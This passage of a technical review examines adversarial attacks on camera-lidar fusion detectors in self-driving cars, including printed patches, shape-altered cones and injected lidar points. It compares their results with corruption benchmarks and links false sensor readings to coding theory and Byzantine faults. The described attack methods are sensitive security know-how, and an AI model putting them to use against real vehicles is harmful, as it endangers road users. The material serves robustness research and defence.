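|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise in the image | Nothing about the model | Hide a vehicle | 0% |
| One optimised patch for all vehicles | The whole model | Hide a vehicle | 64% |
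| Any pixels in the image | The whole model | Hide a vehicle | 94% |
| Up to 200 lidar points, regardless of the image | Nothing about the model | Invent an object | Usually under 5% |
| Up to 200 lidar points in line with a real car | The car's approximate position | Invent an object | Nearly 100% at 15–60 m, counting the best combination |

### One object that deceives both sensors

The attack by Cao and colleagues challenges the assumption that at least one sensor will always give a correct result. It targeted Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. Both use decision-level fusion with fixed merging rules. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the camera and lidar networks both missed the object, because no merging rule can recover an object that neither network found.

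The attack was tested on a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, against four combinations of camera and lidar networks. An attacker who had full knowledge of the networks and could change an object's shape by at most 2 cm succeeded in 91% to 100% of the 100 KITTI scenes used for each object. Random dents of about the same average size made both networks miss the cone in only 8% of scenes.

Cao and colleagues also tested printed objects with real sensors. The lidar network missed a full-size printed cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. This test covered only lidar because the team lost access to the vehicle before testing the camera. To test both sensors, they built a road at 1:6.67 scale and placed a small printed cone at 20 positions. Both networks missed the printed cone at 18 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19.

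In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all 100 comparison runs. The researchers did not test a full-size vehicle with both sensors, or any system that uses a neural network for the fusion itself.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a fusion detector called MMF. They designed an object, up to about 1.6 m wide, that would sit on a car's roof and hide the car from the detector. The same object had to work on every car in a dataset. They added it digitally to the images and lidar data of KITTI and of Xenith, a larger dataset recorded in North American cities.

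Some objects were optimised against only the camera branch of the network or only the lidar branch, to find the source of the errors. Both sensors still registered the object in every test, so these are not single-modality attacks.

| Detector | Object optimised against | Cars hidden, KITTI | Cars hidden, Xenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Nothing (random shape and colours) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Fusion | Lidar branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
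| Fusion | Camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Fusion | Both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| Lidar-only | Lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |

Tu and colleagues concluded that image features cause most of the failures and that adding a camera makes a detector more vulnerable. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. On KITTI, the best attack hid almost the same share of cars from the fusion detector as from the lidar-only one. Fusion also protected considerably against objects optimised for lidar alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) similarly found that fusion models resist single-sensor attacks better than single-sensor models do.

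The object also caused MMF to report vehicles far from it. MMF projects image features into 3D space, so it can attach corrupted features near the roof to distant lidar points that appear close to the roof in the image. Adversarial training combined with a noise-reducing layer cut the share of cars hidden by the attack on Xenith from 43% to 4%, but the share of attacks that caused at least one false detection fell only from 12% to 8%. Tu and colleagues warn that such training may not protect against kinds of attack it did not include.

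Newer detectors don't all share MMF's weakness. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 m ahead of the vehicle. Their white-box attack could change the cone's colours and alter its shape by up to 10 cm. They counted the attack as a success if the highest detection score for a cone within 1 m of the true position fell below 0.3. They tested 181 of 450 placements, chosen because all three detectors had recognised the unaltered cone there.

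They then gave each detector the altered cone in one sensor and the normal cone in the other:

| Sensor data showing the altered cone | BEVFusion-MIT | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 44 of 180 hidden | 181 of 181 hidden |
| Lidar only | 116 of 180 hidden | 51 of 181 hidden |
| Both | 148 of 180 hidden | 181 of 181 hidden |

DeepInteraction is more vulnerable through its camera, and BEVFusion-MIT through its lidar. Cui and colleagues didn't re-optimise the cone for each single-sensor test, so an attack designed for one sensor might hide the cone more often.

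Random changes to the cone's colours barely affected detection, even though the researchers matched them to the attack on a standard measure of visual difference. The average detection score with random colours was 0.45 on BEVFusion-MIT and 0.56 on DeepInteraction, slightly above the scores for the normal cone. Optimising the colours without changing the shape gave scores of 0.37 and 0.03.

### Digital, simulated and physical evidence

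A digital test edits recorded data. It can cover millions of cases, but it assumes that an attacker could deliver exactly those edits to a real sensor. The recorded vehicle also can't react to a wrong detection. In a simulator the vehicle can react, but the sensor data is synthetic. Only physical tests include printing errors, changing light and the difficulty of aiming at a moving car.

The strongest results above come mostly from digital tests. Park, Tu, Cui and their colleagues report no physical tests of their attacks. Cao and colleagues' test on a miniature road is the only physical test in these studies in which an object fooled a camera and a lidar together.

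The wider literature has the same gap. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven targeted systems that combine several sensors, and some of those seven manipulated just one sensor. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests, few of them in varied weather or lighting.

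The review also found 16 studies that proposed defences based on multiple sensors, often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, likewise lists the fragility of multi-sensor perception among the field's overlooked problems.

### What a failed attack shows

A random failure test estimates a detector's miss rate with a known margin of error. If a detector finds a car under all of 3,000 randomly drawn mud patterns, its true miss rate for such patterns is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. More draws would narrow the margin.

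An attack test has no such margin, because the search for a harmful input isn't a random sample of the allowed changes. If the search succeeds, it proves that a harmful input exists. If it fails, a better search may still find one. Let a be the detector's accuracy under the best attack found so far. The test then establishes only that

R ≤ a

and R may be far below a. A minimum level of robustness requires a proof that covers every allowed change. Cao and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for such proofs handled only small digital changes to 2D images, and that extending them to 3D objects was an open problem.

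In their own experiments on the cone, a genetic algorithm, which tries many shapes and recombines the best ones, succeeded in 9% of scenes. Their main method, which calculates how each surface point affects the detection scores, succeeded in 100%. Both attacks used the same networks, scenes and 2 cm limit, and the genetic algorithm had twice as many trials. An evaluator who used only the genetic algorithm would have wrongly reported that the system resists attack in 91% of scenes.

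Cui and colleagues found a similar gap on BEVFusion-MIT. They adapted Cao and colleagues' method to produce one altered cone for all scenes and compared it with their own:

| Attack | BEVFusion-MIT | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted older method, shape only | 3% | 73% |
| AdvMTO, shape only | 60% | 34% |
| AdvMTO, colours only | 23% | 100% |
| AdvMTO, shape and colours | 81% | 100% |

Neither attack method reliably finds the worst case. BEVFusion-MIT looked almost immune to the older method, but the newer one hid the cone 20 times as often by changing only its shape, even though it could move the surface less (10 cm in total, against 20 cm along each axis). On DeepInteraction, however, the older method found more successful shapes.

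Cui and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for several of their comparisons by resampling the scenes 10,000 times. These intervals estimate how much the results would vary with other scenes, but they can't account for a stronger attack that nobody has tried.

Weak attacks can also produce the wrong robustness ranking. When only shape is changed, BEVFusion-MIT looks far more robust than DeepInteraction under the older method, but less robust under AdvMTO. It is fairer to compare detectors using the most successful known attack on each. For shape changes, those attacks succeed 60% of the time against BEVFusion-MIT and 73% against DeepInteraction, though a better attack could reverse the order again.

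## The same models under random corruption and under attack

At least five fusion detectors have a published tolerance score and a published result under camera attack. The attack results come from Cheng and colleagues, who used patches that affect only the camera. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on two of the five in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*.

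### Which parts of the image matter

Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion detectors (BEVFusion-MIT, BEVFusion-PKU, TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting) and, for comparison, the camera-only BEVFormer. They assumed a white-box attacker and chose to attack the camera because a printed patch costs far less than laser equipment for injecting false lidar points.

Before making any patches, they mapped how sensitive each detector is to different parts of the image. An optimiser paints a pattern p over the original image x, and a mask M, with values between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the paint replaces each part of the image:

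x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

The optimiser adjusts p and M together to make this sum as small as possible:

mean squared detection score + mean squared value of M

The first term shrinks as the detector's confidence in its boxes falls, and the second shrinks as the paint gets fainter or covers less of the image. After 2,000 rounds, M is high mainly where paint lowers the scores a lot, so it maps the detector's sensitivity to paint.

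For both BEVFusion models, M was high across the whole scene, including the road. For the other five detectors, it was concentrated on vehicles and pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues call a detector object-sensitive if its average M is more than three times as high on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

### A patch on the road and a patch on a car

For the road attack, they chose a nuScenes scene in which the recording vehicle waits at a traffic light. They computed a patch from the first 245 frames and tested it on the other 245. The patch measures 2 m by 2.5 m, lies flat on the road 7 m ahead of the vehicle, and is meant to lower the detection score of every object in view.

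The other attack targets one car driving ahead of the recording vehicle in a different scene. The patch is 1 m square and covers about a ninth of the car's rear. Cheng and colleagues again computed it from the first half of the scene and tested it on the second half, which has 130 frames.

| Detector | mAP without road patch | mAP with road patch | Target car's score without patch | Target car's score with patch | Share of score lost |
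|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 | 69% |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 | 83% |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 | 79% |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 | 76% |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 | 90% |

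The mAP values cover seven object classes in one scene, so they aren't comparable with scores on the full validation set.

The road patch greatly reduced the accuracy of the two globally sensitive detectors and barely affected the others. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.99 to 0.24 on BEVFusion-PKU and to 0.34 on BEVFusion-MIT, although the patch did not alter the lidar data.

The patch on the car worked against all six fusion detectors, bringing the car's average score below the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues require to count a box as a detection. The patch hardly changed the mAP for other objects in the scene.

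TransFusion lost only 3.9 mAP when Bai and colleagues zeroed all of its image features. Yet a patch covering a ninth of a car's rear removed 89% of the car's score, almost the same share as on BEVFormer, which doesn't use lidar. The comparison isn't exact, because Cheng and colleagues didn't measure this car's score with the cameras off. Still, an engineer relying on the zeroed-feature test would hardly have expected the patch to work.

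### Conditions for the patches to work

These results come from one scene per attack, with patches computed on earlier frames of the same scene. An attacker would need full knowledge of the detector and a recording of the place or the target car.

The road patch also works only at short range. In a separate test on BEVFusion-PKU, a larger patch (3 m by 5 m) lowered mAP by 59% to 71% at distances between 7 and 9 m. The loss was 9% at 9.5 m and less than 1% at 10 m. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 9 m in about two thirds of a second, so the patch mainly endangers stationary or slow-moving vehicles, such as those waiting at a crossing.

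Patches on cars work at longer range if they are large enough. Cheng and colleagues tested several sizes on DeepInteraction in CARLA, a driving simulator. A 1 m square patch lowered the target's score by 78% at 15 m. A 0.5 m square patch lowered it by 79% at 5 m but by only 4% at 15 m.

For the physical test, the researchers printed a road patch and used a phone on a tripod to photograph three people standing near it. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded nuScenes frames with these photographs. The lidar data and the other five camera views came from the original recording, in which other pedestrians stood in similar positions. The patch lowered the three people's average detection score on BEVFusion-PKU from 0.672 to 0.217.

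The pattern survived printing and photography in this test, but no vehicle with both sensors drove towards the patch, so the test doesn't show how a moving vehicle would react. Cheng and colleagues did not run a full test on a real vehicle, citing cost and safety.

### Random camera noise in the same study

Cheng and colleagues also corrupted the sensor data at random, giving random values to randomly chosen camera pixels and moving randomly chosen lidar points to random positions. They altered one sensor at a time and measured accuracy on a small sample of nuScenes. Lidar noise reduced the fusion detectors' accuracy considerably more than image noise did.

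They took this as a sign that the camera contributes less to detection, so an attack through it might be difficult. Published accuracy figures also suggest that the camera contributes less. DeepInteraction reaches 69.2 mAP when trained on lidar alone and 69.9 when trained on both sensors, a gain of less than one point.

But a patch in the camera image reduced DeepInteraction's score for the target car by 83%. A sensor's contribution to average accuracy therefore doesn't limit the harm that false data from it can do. The noise test and the patch tests used different scenes and measures, so comparing them doesn't show how many times more harmful a computed pattern is than a random one.

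### Five detectors with both kinds of result

The two tolerance benchmarks cover different versions of BEVFusion. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the MIT version in MultiCorrupt, and Yu and colleagues tested the PKU version on nuScenes-R.

The table shows the share of accuracy or detection score that each detector keeps. The MultiCorrupt columns use NDS, and the nuScenes-R columns use mAP. The nuScenes-R camera column averages three kinds of camera failure and misaligned calibration. A dash means the detector wasn't tested.

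| Detector | MultiCorrupt, all | MultiCorrupt, camera only | nuScenes-R, all | nuScenes-R, camera | Patch on car | Patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.865 | 0.95 | – | – | – | – |
| SparseFusion | 0.834 | 0.96 | – | – | – | – |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.830 | 0.97 | – | – | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| TransFusion | 0.824 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.795 | 0.91 | – | – | 0.17 | 1.00 |
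| BEVFusion-PKU | – | – | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| PointAugmenting | – | – | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| UVTR | – | – | – | – | 0.21 | 1.01 |

BEVFusion-MIT ranks first on MultiCorrupt's overall score, followed by TransFusion and then DeepInteraction. Under the patch on the car, BEVFusion-MIT also comes first, but DeepInteraction does better than TransFusion. Under the road patch, BEVFusion-MIT comes last and the other two are tied. The tolerance ranking therefore roughly matches the results of one attack and contradicts those of the other, even though both attacks use printed patterns that only the camera picks up.

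Tolerance of camera damage predicts resistance to the patch on the car no better than the overall score does, even though the patch attacks the camera and the overall score includes lidar damage. TransFusion has the highest camera tolerance in both benchmarks but lost the largest share of its score to this patch.

The two benchmarks allow six comparisons between pairs of detectors, three in each. The detector with the higher camera tolerance also keeps more of its score under the patch on the car in only one of them, BEVFusion-MIT against DeepInteraction. In all four comparisons involving TransFusion, the detector with the higher camera tolerance keeps less of its score. In the sixth, BEVFusion-PKU and PointAugmenting keep almost the same share of their scores under attack.

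There are only six comparisons, and they aren't independent, because TransFusion appears in four of them. The detectors also differ in backbone, fusion method and training. The data can show that a high tolerance score doesn't ensure a good result under attack, but not whether tolerance and attack resistance are correlated across fusion detectors in general.

CMT and SparseFusion, the two most tolerant detectors in MultiCorrupt, would be especially useful additions to this comparison, CMT more so because of its masked-modal training. Cheng and colleagues didn't attack either detector, and there appears to be no later published attack on them. Cui and colleagues attacked BEVFusion-MIT, DeepInteraction and BEVFormer in November 2026. The survey by Li and colleagues lists other recent attacks, such as DejaVu (2025), which disturbs the timing between sensors, but it doesn't name CMT or SparseFusion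 as a target.

### Bird's-eye-view detectors in both kinds of test

Zhu and colleagues tested whether detectors that build a bird's-eye-view map are more robust than those that don't. They ran seven detectors, five of them camera-only, on the nuScenes validation set. Among the camera-only detectors, BEVDet, BEVDepth and BEVFormer build such a map, while FCOS3D and DETR3D don't.

To measure tolerance, they applied twelve standard image corruptions, including noise, blur and compression, at one severity. They then ran several white-box attacks. One changes every pixel slightly, in ten steps that each increase the detector's error. The attack's strength is the largest permitted change to a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Other attacks put a patch on every object, with a pattern that is either new for each frame or the same throughout a scene.

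The table shows mAP for the camera-only detectors, in order of their average under corruption.

| Detector | Bird's-eye-view map | Clean | Average of 12 corruptions | Every pixel, change of up to 1 | New 5% patches each frame | 5% patches fixed for the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Yes | 37.0 | 23.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| DETR3D | No | 34.7 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 16.3 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 33.2 | 17.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
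| BEVDet | Yes | 29.2 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| FCOS3D | No | 29.8 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Zhu and colleagues concluded that bird's-eye-view detectors tend to be steadier under natural corruption but weaker under attack. FCOS3D is the clearest example, with the lowest average under corruption but the highest mAP when the attacker can change every pixel.

The five detectors form ten pairs. When the attacker can change every pixel, the detector with the higher average under corruption also does better under attack in only one pair. The same is true of five pairs when the attacker uses new patches in each frame, and of eight when the patches are fixed for the scene. Tolerance of corruption is therefore a poor predictor of robustness against the least restricted of these attackers, but a fairly good one against an attacker who must use one pattern per object throughout the scene.

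This pattern is suggestive, though some of the differences are tiny and each detector uses only one type of sensor. Part of the pattern may come from BEVFormer's use of earlier frames. Zhu and colleagues compared BEVFormer with a version that ignores earlier frames. Under patches fixed for the scene, the version that uses them scored 35.0 NDS and the version that ignores them scored 30.3.

They also looked for the source of the weakness by comparing BEVFormer with DETR3D, which uses the same image backbone. The attack disturbed the backbone's features by almost the same amount in both, so they traced the difference to later stages. In BEVFormer's map, the attack produced strong activity in areas without objects, which led to many false boxes. They attribute this to the many redundant features in a map of the whole surrounding space, which an attack can corrupt. However, the mAP gap between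 the two detectors under attack is small.

### Two fusion detectors against the guarantee

Of the remaining two detectors, the bird's-eye-view detector, BEVFusion-MIT, has no advantage over TransFusion under corruption. TransFusion is slightly ahead on average, but Zhu and colleagues call the difference negligible.

Their results also allow a direct test of the guarantee that no camera attack lowers accuracy much below its level with the cameras missing. The table combines their results with the scores without camera input that Zhang and colleagues measured for BEVFusion-MIT and Bai and colleagues measured for TransFusion.

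| Camera input | BEVFusion-MIT mAP | TransFusion mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| **Missing** | **56.2** | **61.7** |
| One 10% patch pattern per object class | 61.4 | 65.0 |
| 10% patches fixed for the scene | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| New 10% patches each frame | 29.1 | 46.5 |
| Every pixel, change of up to 1 | 30.7 | 48.7 |
| Every pixel, change of up to 8 | 7.5 | 28.3 |

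The guarantee fails for both detectors. BEVFusion-MIT scores 56.2 mAP without cameras but at most 7.5 when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8, about 3% of the scale. TransFusion scores 61.7 without cameras and at most 28.3 under the same attack. The scores without cameras come from different trained versions of the detectors, but their clean scores were only 1.6 points lower, far too little to explain the gap.

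Changing every pixel in six cameras requires access to the vehicle's data, for example through compromised software. The patch results are more relevant to an attacker on the street. A pattern computed once for each object class left both detectors above their scores without cameras, so the guarantee held against that attack. Patches fixed for a scene pushed both below those scores, by about 3 points for TransFusion and 7 for BEVFusion-MIT. Even this attack requires a patch on every object in the scene.

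BEVFusion-MIT looked much more robust under a weaker search, still scoring 50.6 mAP when Zhu and colleagues used a single large step instead of ten small ones, with the same limit of 8.

Tolerance of benign failure is a better guide to which detector is more robust to attack when the pair is TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT. TransFusion tolerates camera damage better, both in these tests and in MultiCorrupt, and it is more robust in every image attack in the table. When Zhu and colleagues altered only the lidar points, BEVFusion-MIT was more robust, and it also tolerates lidar damage better in MultiCorrupt. So for this pair, the detector that better tolerates damage to a sensor is also more robust to attacks on that sensor. With only two detectors, however, a random guess has an even chance of picking the more robust one.

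Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to where each model gets its object candidates, which is the fused map for BEVFusion-MIT and lidar for TransFusion. When the team altered both sensors' data, BEVFusion-MIT tended to be more vulnerable.

### Why the two studies rank TransFusion differently

When patches were placed on objects, Zhu and colleagues found TransFusion more robust than BEVFusion-MIT, while Cheng and colleagues found that TransFusion lost a larger share of its score. Both results can be correct because the two groups measured different things.

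Cheng and colleagues put a patch on one car and recorded its detection score. Zhu and colleagues put patches on all objects and measured mAP, which depends on how boxes rank by score. Suppose a detector scores ten real cars at 0.6 and ten false boxes at 0.05. If patches lower the cars' scores to 0.1, the cars still rank above the false boxes, and average precision doesn't change. But a vehicle that discards boxes below 0.3 would miss all ten cars.

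Global sensitivity may add to the difference. On BEVFusion-MIT, a patch on one object can also disturb the detection of its neighbours, which lowers mAP further when every object carries a patch. Neither group tested these explanations. For a safety case, the result at the threshold the vehicle uses is more informative than mAP or an average score.

### BEVFusion-PKU and the image backbone

Liang and colleagues designed BEVFusion-PKU with two independent streams so that it could tolerate lidar failure. Each stream builds its own bird's-eye-view map, and the lidar stream can be any of several existing detectors. They train each stream separately, then both together for another nine epochs.

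To fuse the maps, the detector concatenates them and applies a convolution, which gives a combined map F with many channels. It then computes

fused map = σ(W · average(F)) · F

average(F) is the mean of each channel over the whole map, W is a learned matrix, and σ converts each result into a weight between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies each channel by its weight, so it can emphasise the channels that are useful in the current scene.

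Liang and colleagues report that BEVFusion-PKU beats earlier detectors by 15.7 to 28.9 mAP under simulated lidar failure. That lead depends on special training that randomly removes lidar points inside object boxes. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* cites 41.5 to 50.3 mAP for BEVFusion in three lidar-failure scenarios. The top score, 50.3, is exactly 15.7 points above TransFusion's 34.6 under object failure on nuScenes-R, so it probably comes from the specially trained PKU version. Yu and colleagues measured 39.2 for BEVFusion-PKU in the same object-failure test, which suggests that the training accounts for much of the lead.

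On nuScenes-R, BEVFusion-PKU had the highest overall tolerance of the four fusion detectors, but under the road patch it lost more accuracy than any other detector that Cheng and colleagues tested. Its independent camera stream doesn't seem enough to explain the loss, even though a detector that can work from images alone may rely on them more. UVTR's candidates don't depend on lidar either, and the road patch didn't affect it.

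Cheng and colleagues point instead to the image backbone. Both BEVFusion models use Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other through attention. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use versions of ResNet, a convolutional network whose filters usually cover only 3 × 3 pixels. A pattern on the road can therefore influence the features computed for a pedestrian some distance away more easily in Swin Transformer than in ResNet.

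To check this, they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet50 backbone and repeated the sensitivity mapping. The sensitive regions were more concentrated on objects. Since the rest of the design stayed the same, this is better evidence than a comparison between different detectors. But they compared only the sensitivity maps and didn't repeat the road attack on the retrained model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

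They recommend ResNet50 as the safer backbone. But in their own results, the patch on the car cut the target car's score by 79% to 89% in the three fusion detectors they list as using ResNet, and by 69% and 76% in the two with Swin Transformer. Switching to ResNet50 might protect against patches on the road without helping against patches on objects.

Ordinary failure tests wouldn't reveal this difference between backbones. A missing-camera test removes the whole image, so it can't show whether a detector is sensitive to the road or only to objects. Mud on the lens covers random parts of the image, and the benchmark averages over them. In Yu and colleagues' mud test, BEVFusion-PKU scored 65.3 mAP and TransFusion 65.5.

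## Missing readings and false readings

TransFusion loses little accuracy when its image features are set to zero, yet a patch on a car's rear can remove most of that car's detection score. Both results are possible because the system can detect that an image is absent (a missing reading), but a misleading image (a false reading) looks valid.

### One car and two pieces of evidence

Suppose a detector turns each sensor's data into a number that measures the evidence for a car at a certain spot. Positive numbers count for a car, negative numbers count against it, and a missing sensor counts as 0. With camera evidence c and lidar evidence l, the detector outputs a car if

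c + l > 0

For one real car, c is +2 and l is +3.

| Situation | Camera | Lidar | Sum | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors intact | +2 | +3 | +5 | Detected |
| Camera missing | 0 | +3 | +3 | Detected |
| Lidar missing | +2 | 0 | +2 | Detected |
| Camera under attack | −4 | +3 | −1 | Missed |

Let −m be the lowest value to which an attacker can push the camera evidence. The detector finds the car without a camera if the lidar evidence l is greater than 0, but it finds the car under every camera attack only if l > m.

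A test with the camera switched off checks only whether l > 0 and doesn't measure m. Two detectors with l = 3 both pass, even if m is 1 for one and 4 for the other. Masked-modal training has the same limitation because it prepares the detector for a camera value of 0 but not for −4.

The two conditions share the term l. If m were about the same for all detectors, those with stronger lidar evidence would do better in both tests, and tolerance would correctly rank their resistance to attack. The ranking becomes unreliable when m varies a lot between detectors.

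A detector may learn to produce strong negative evidence because it is useful on ordinary data. Suppose c and l are natural logarithms of likelihood ratios, the sensors err independently, and a car is as likely as no car beforehand. The correct way to combine c and l is then to add them, with a missing sensor contributing 0. If the camera value is −4, the image is about 55 times as likely without a car as with one. Training for accuracy rewards a detector in which a clear view of empty road outweighs a few stray lidar points.

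TransFusion's detection score has a similar structure. It is the geometric mean of a heatmap value and a class probability, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. If altered image features push the class probability below 0.09, the score falls below 0.3 even when the heatmap value is at its maximum of 1.

### Limiting the camera's influence

One remedy is to cap the camera's contribution, for example to between −2 and +2. The attacked camera then contributes −2 instead of −4, so the sum is +1 and the detector finds the car. A cap of B protects every car with l > B, whatever the attacker does to the image. A distant car with only a few lidar points might have l = 1, so a camera attack could still hide it.

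The cap does harm when the camera is right and the lidar is wrong. Suppose spray reflects the laser and produces l = +3 where there is no car, while the camera correctly gives −4. Without the cap, the sum is −1 and the detector outputs nothing. The cap raises the sum to +1, and the vehicle may brake for a car that doesn't exist. The cap can also hide a real car. If a wet black car reflects too little laser light and l is −3, a camera value of +4 is enough to detect it, but a capped value of +2 isn't.

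The spray and the attacked car produce the same pair of numbers, −4 from the camera and +3 from the lidar. No rule that uses only those two numbers can detect the attacked car and reject the spray, whether it adds them, multiplies them or feeds them into a neural network. A designer can choose to trust the lidar whenever the two sensors disagree in this way. Camera attacks then can't hide such a car, but an attacker who injects false lidar points can make the detector report a car that isn't there, even when the camera's score is −4.

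### Erasures and errors

Coding theory makes this limit exact. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged transmission. A missing reading corresponds to an erasure, which is a blank symbol whose position the receiver can see, and a false reading corresponds to an error, which is a symbol that has changed into another valid symbol.

The valid transmissions are called codewords, and the code's minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which any two of them differ. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2014), in *The Fundamental Question*, a chapter of their coding theory textbook, show that such a code can:

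- correct d − 1 erasures;
- detect d − 1 errors;
- correct (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

A code can recover from d − 1 erasures if any two of its codewords differ in at least d positions. With d − 1 positions blank, any two codewords still differ in at least one of the others, so only one codeword fits what the receiver sees.

Errors are harder to correct because the receiver doesn't know which positions to ignore. It can at best pick the codeword closest to what arrived. If t symbols have changed and another codeword is at least as close as the true one, the two codewords differ in at most 2t positions. Any two codewords differ in at least d positions, so the receiver picks correctly when 2t < d. With more errors, an attacker can change half of the positions where two codewords differ, which leaves the received word equally close to both.

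Suppose that two sensors each report whether a car is present. The codewords are (present, present) and (absent, absent), which differ in two positions, so d = 2. If the receiver gets (present, blank), it can decode this as (present, present). If it gets (present, absent), one reading must be false, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A defence would need other information to identify the false reading and discard it, which would turn the error into an erasure.

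A third sensor allows a majority vote. The table extends the count to more sensors that report the same fact.

| Sensors | Missing readings corrected | False readings detected | False readings corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Adding a fourth sensor to a three-sensor system lets it tolerate the loss of one more sensor but doesn't let it correct another false reading. Tolerance of missing readings can therefore improve while robustness to attack stays the same.

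Failures and attacks also use the same redundancy. A code with minimum distance d can correct e errors and s erasures if 2e + s < d, so each false reading uses as much redundancy as two missing ones. With three sensors, a system can correct one false reading on a clear day. If fog disables one sensor, the system can detect a false reading from the remaining two but not correct it.

### Voting and Byzantine faults

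The same count applies to computers that vote on a result. If at most m of them are wrong, 2m + 1 computers guarantee a correct majority, provided that everyone counting the votes receives the same ones.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) shows that without that condition, one faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor method by sending different values to the other two. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty processor. Tolerating m such faults takes 3m + 1 processors, or 2m + 1 if they sign their messages digitally.

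*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explained the result with a story that gave these faults their name. A commander sends two lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders.

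Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to obey an order to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

A traitor who sends nothing is easier to handle than one who sends false messages. Lamport and colleagues assume that the generals can detect a missing message, and their algorithm treats a missing order as "retreat", so a traitor can't block a decision by staying silent.

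The relevant count is 2m + 1 for a single fusion network that receives one copy of each sensor's data. The stricter count applies if several computers in the vehicle have to agree and a compromised sensor link can send each of them different data.

### Estimating a state from attacked sensors

The sensors in these examples all measure the same thing, but control theorists have proved similar results for sensors that measure different quantities. They consider a system whose state, such as the position and speed of several objects, changes over time according to a known linear rule. Each sensor measures some combination of the quantities in the state, and a computer has to reconstruct the whole state from the readings.

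Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, let an attacker set the readings of up to q sensors to any values. Earlier work on faults usually assumed that disturbances were bounded or followed a probability distribution, but an attack need not satisfy either assumption. Fawzi et al. proved that, without noise, a computer can always recover the state if and only if every pair of different states produces different readings on more than 2q sensors. The number of sensors that distinguish two states corresponds to the distance between two codewords in an error-correcting code.

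Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, expressed the condition in terms of sensor loss. They call a system s-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s sensors are removed. To withstand attacks on s sensors, the system must be 2s-sparse observable, so it must be able to lose twice as many sensors as the attacker can corrupt. Correct recovery is impossible in general if the attacker controls at least half of the sensors, which in a two-sensor system means just one. A recent survey, *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), gives the same 2s condition.

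Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, made the link to coding theory explicit by treating each sensor's readings over time as one symbol. In one of their examples, any two of five sensors are enough to determine the state. The minimum distance is 4, so the system can lose any three sensors. But an attacker who controls two sensors can defeat it, because the readings of sensors 2 and 3 can then fit one state while those of sensors 4 and 5 fit another, and sensor 1 fits both.

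Mishra and colleagues also dealt with noise, which complicates voting because even sensors that aren't under attack no longer agree exactly. If at most k of p sensors are under attack, their algorithm makes a separate estimate from every group of p − k sensors. It accepts a group only if each of its readings, or each small subset of readings that is enough to determine the state, stays consistent with the group's estimate over a long period. With five sensors and at most one under attack, the algorithm runs five estimates in parallel.

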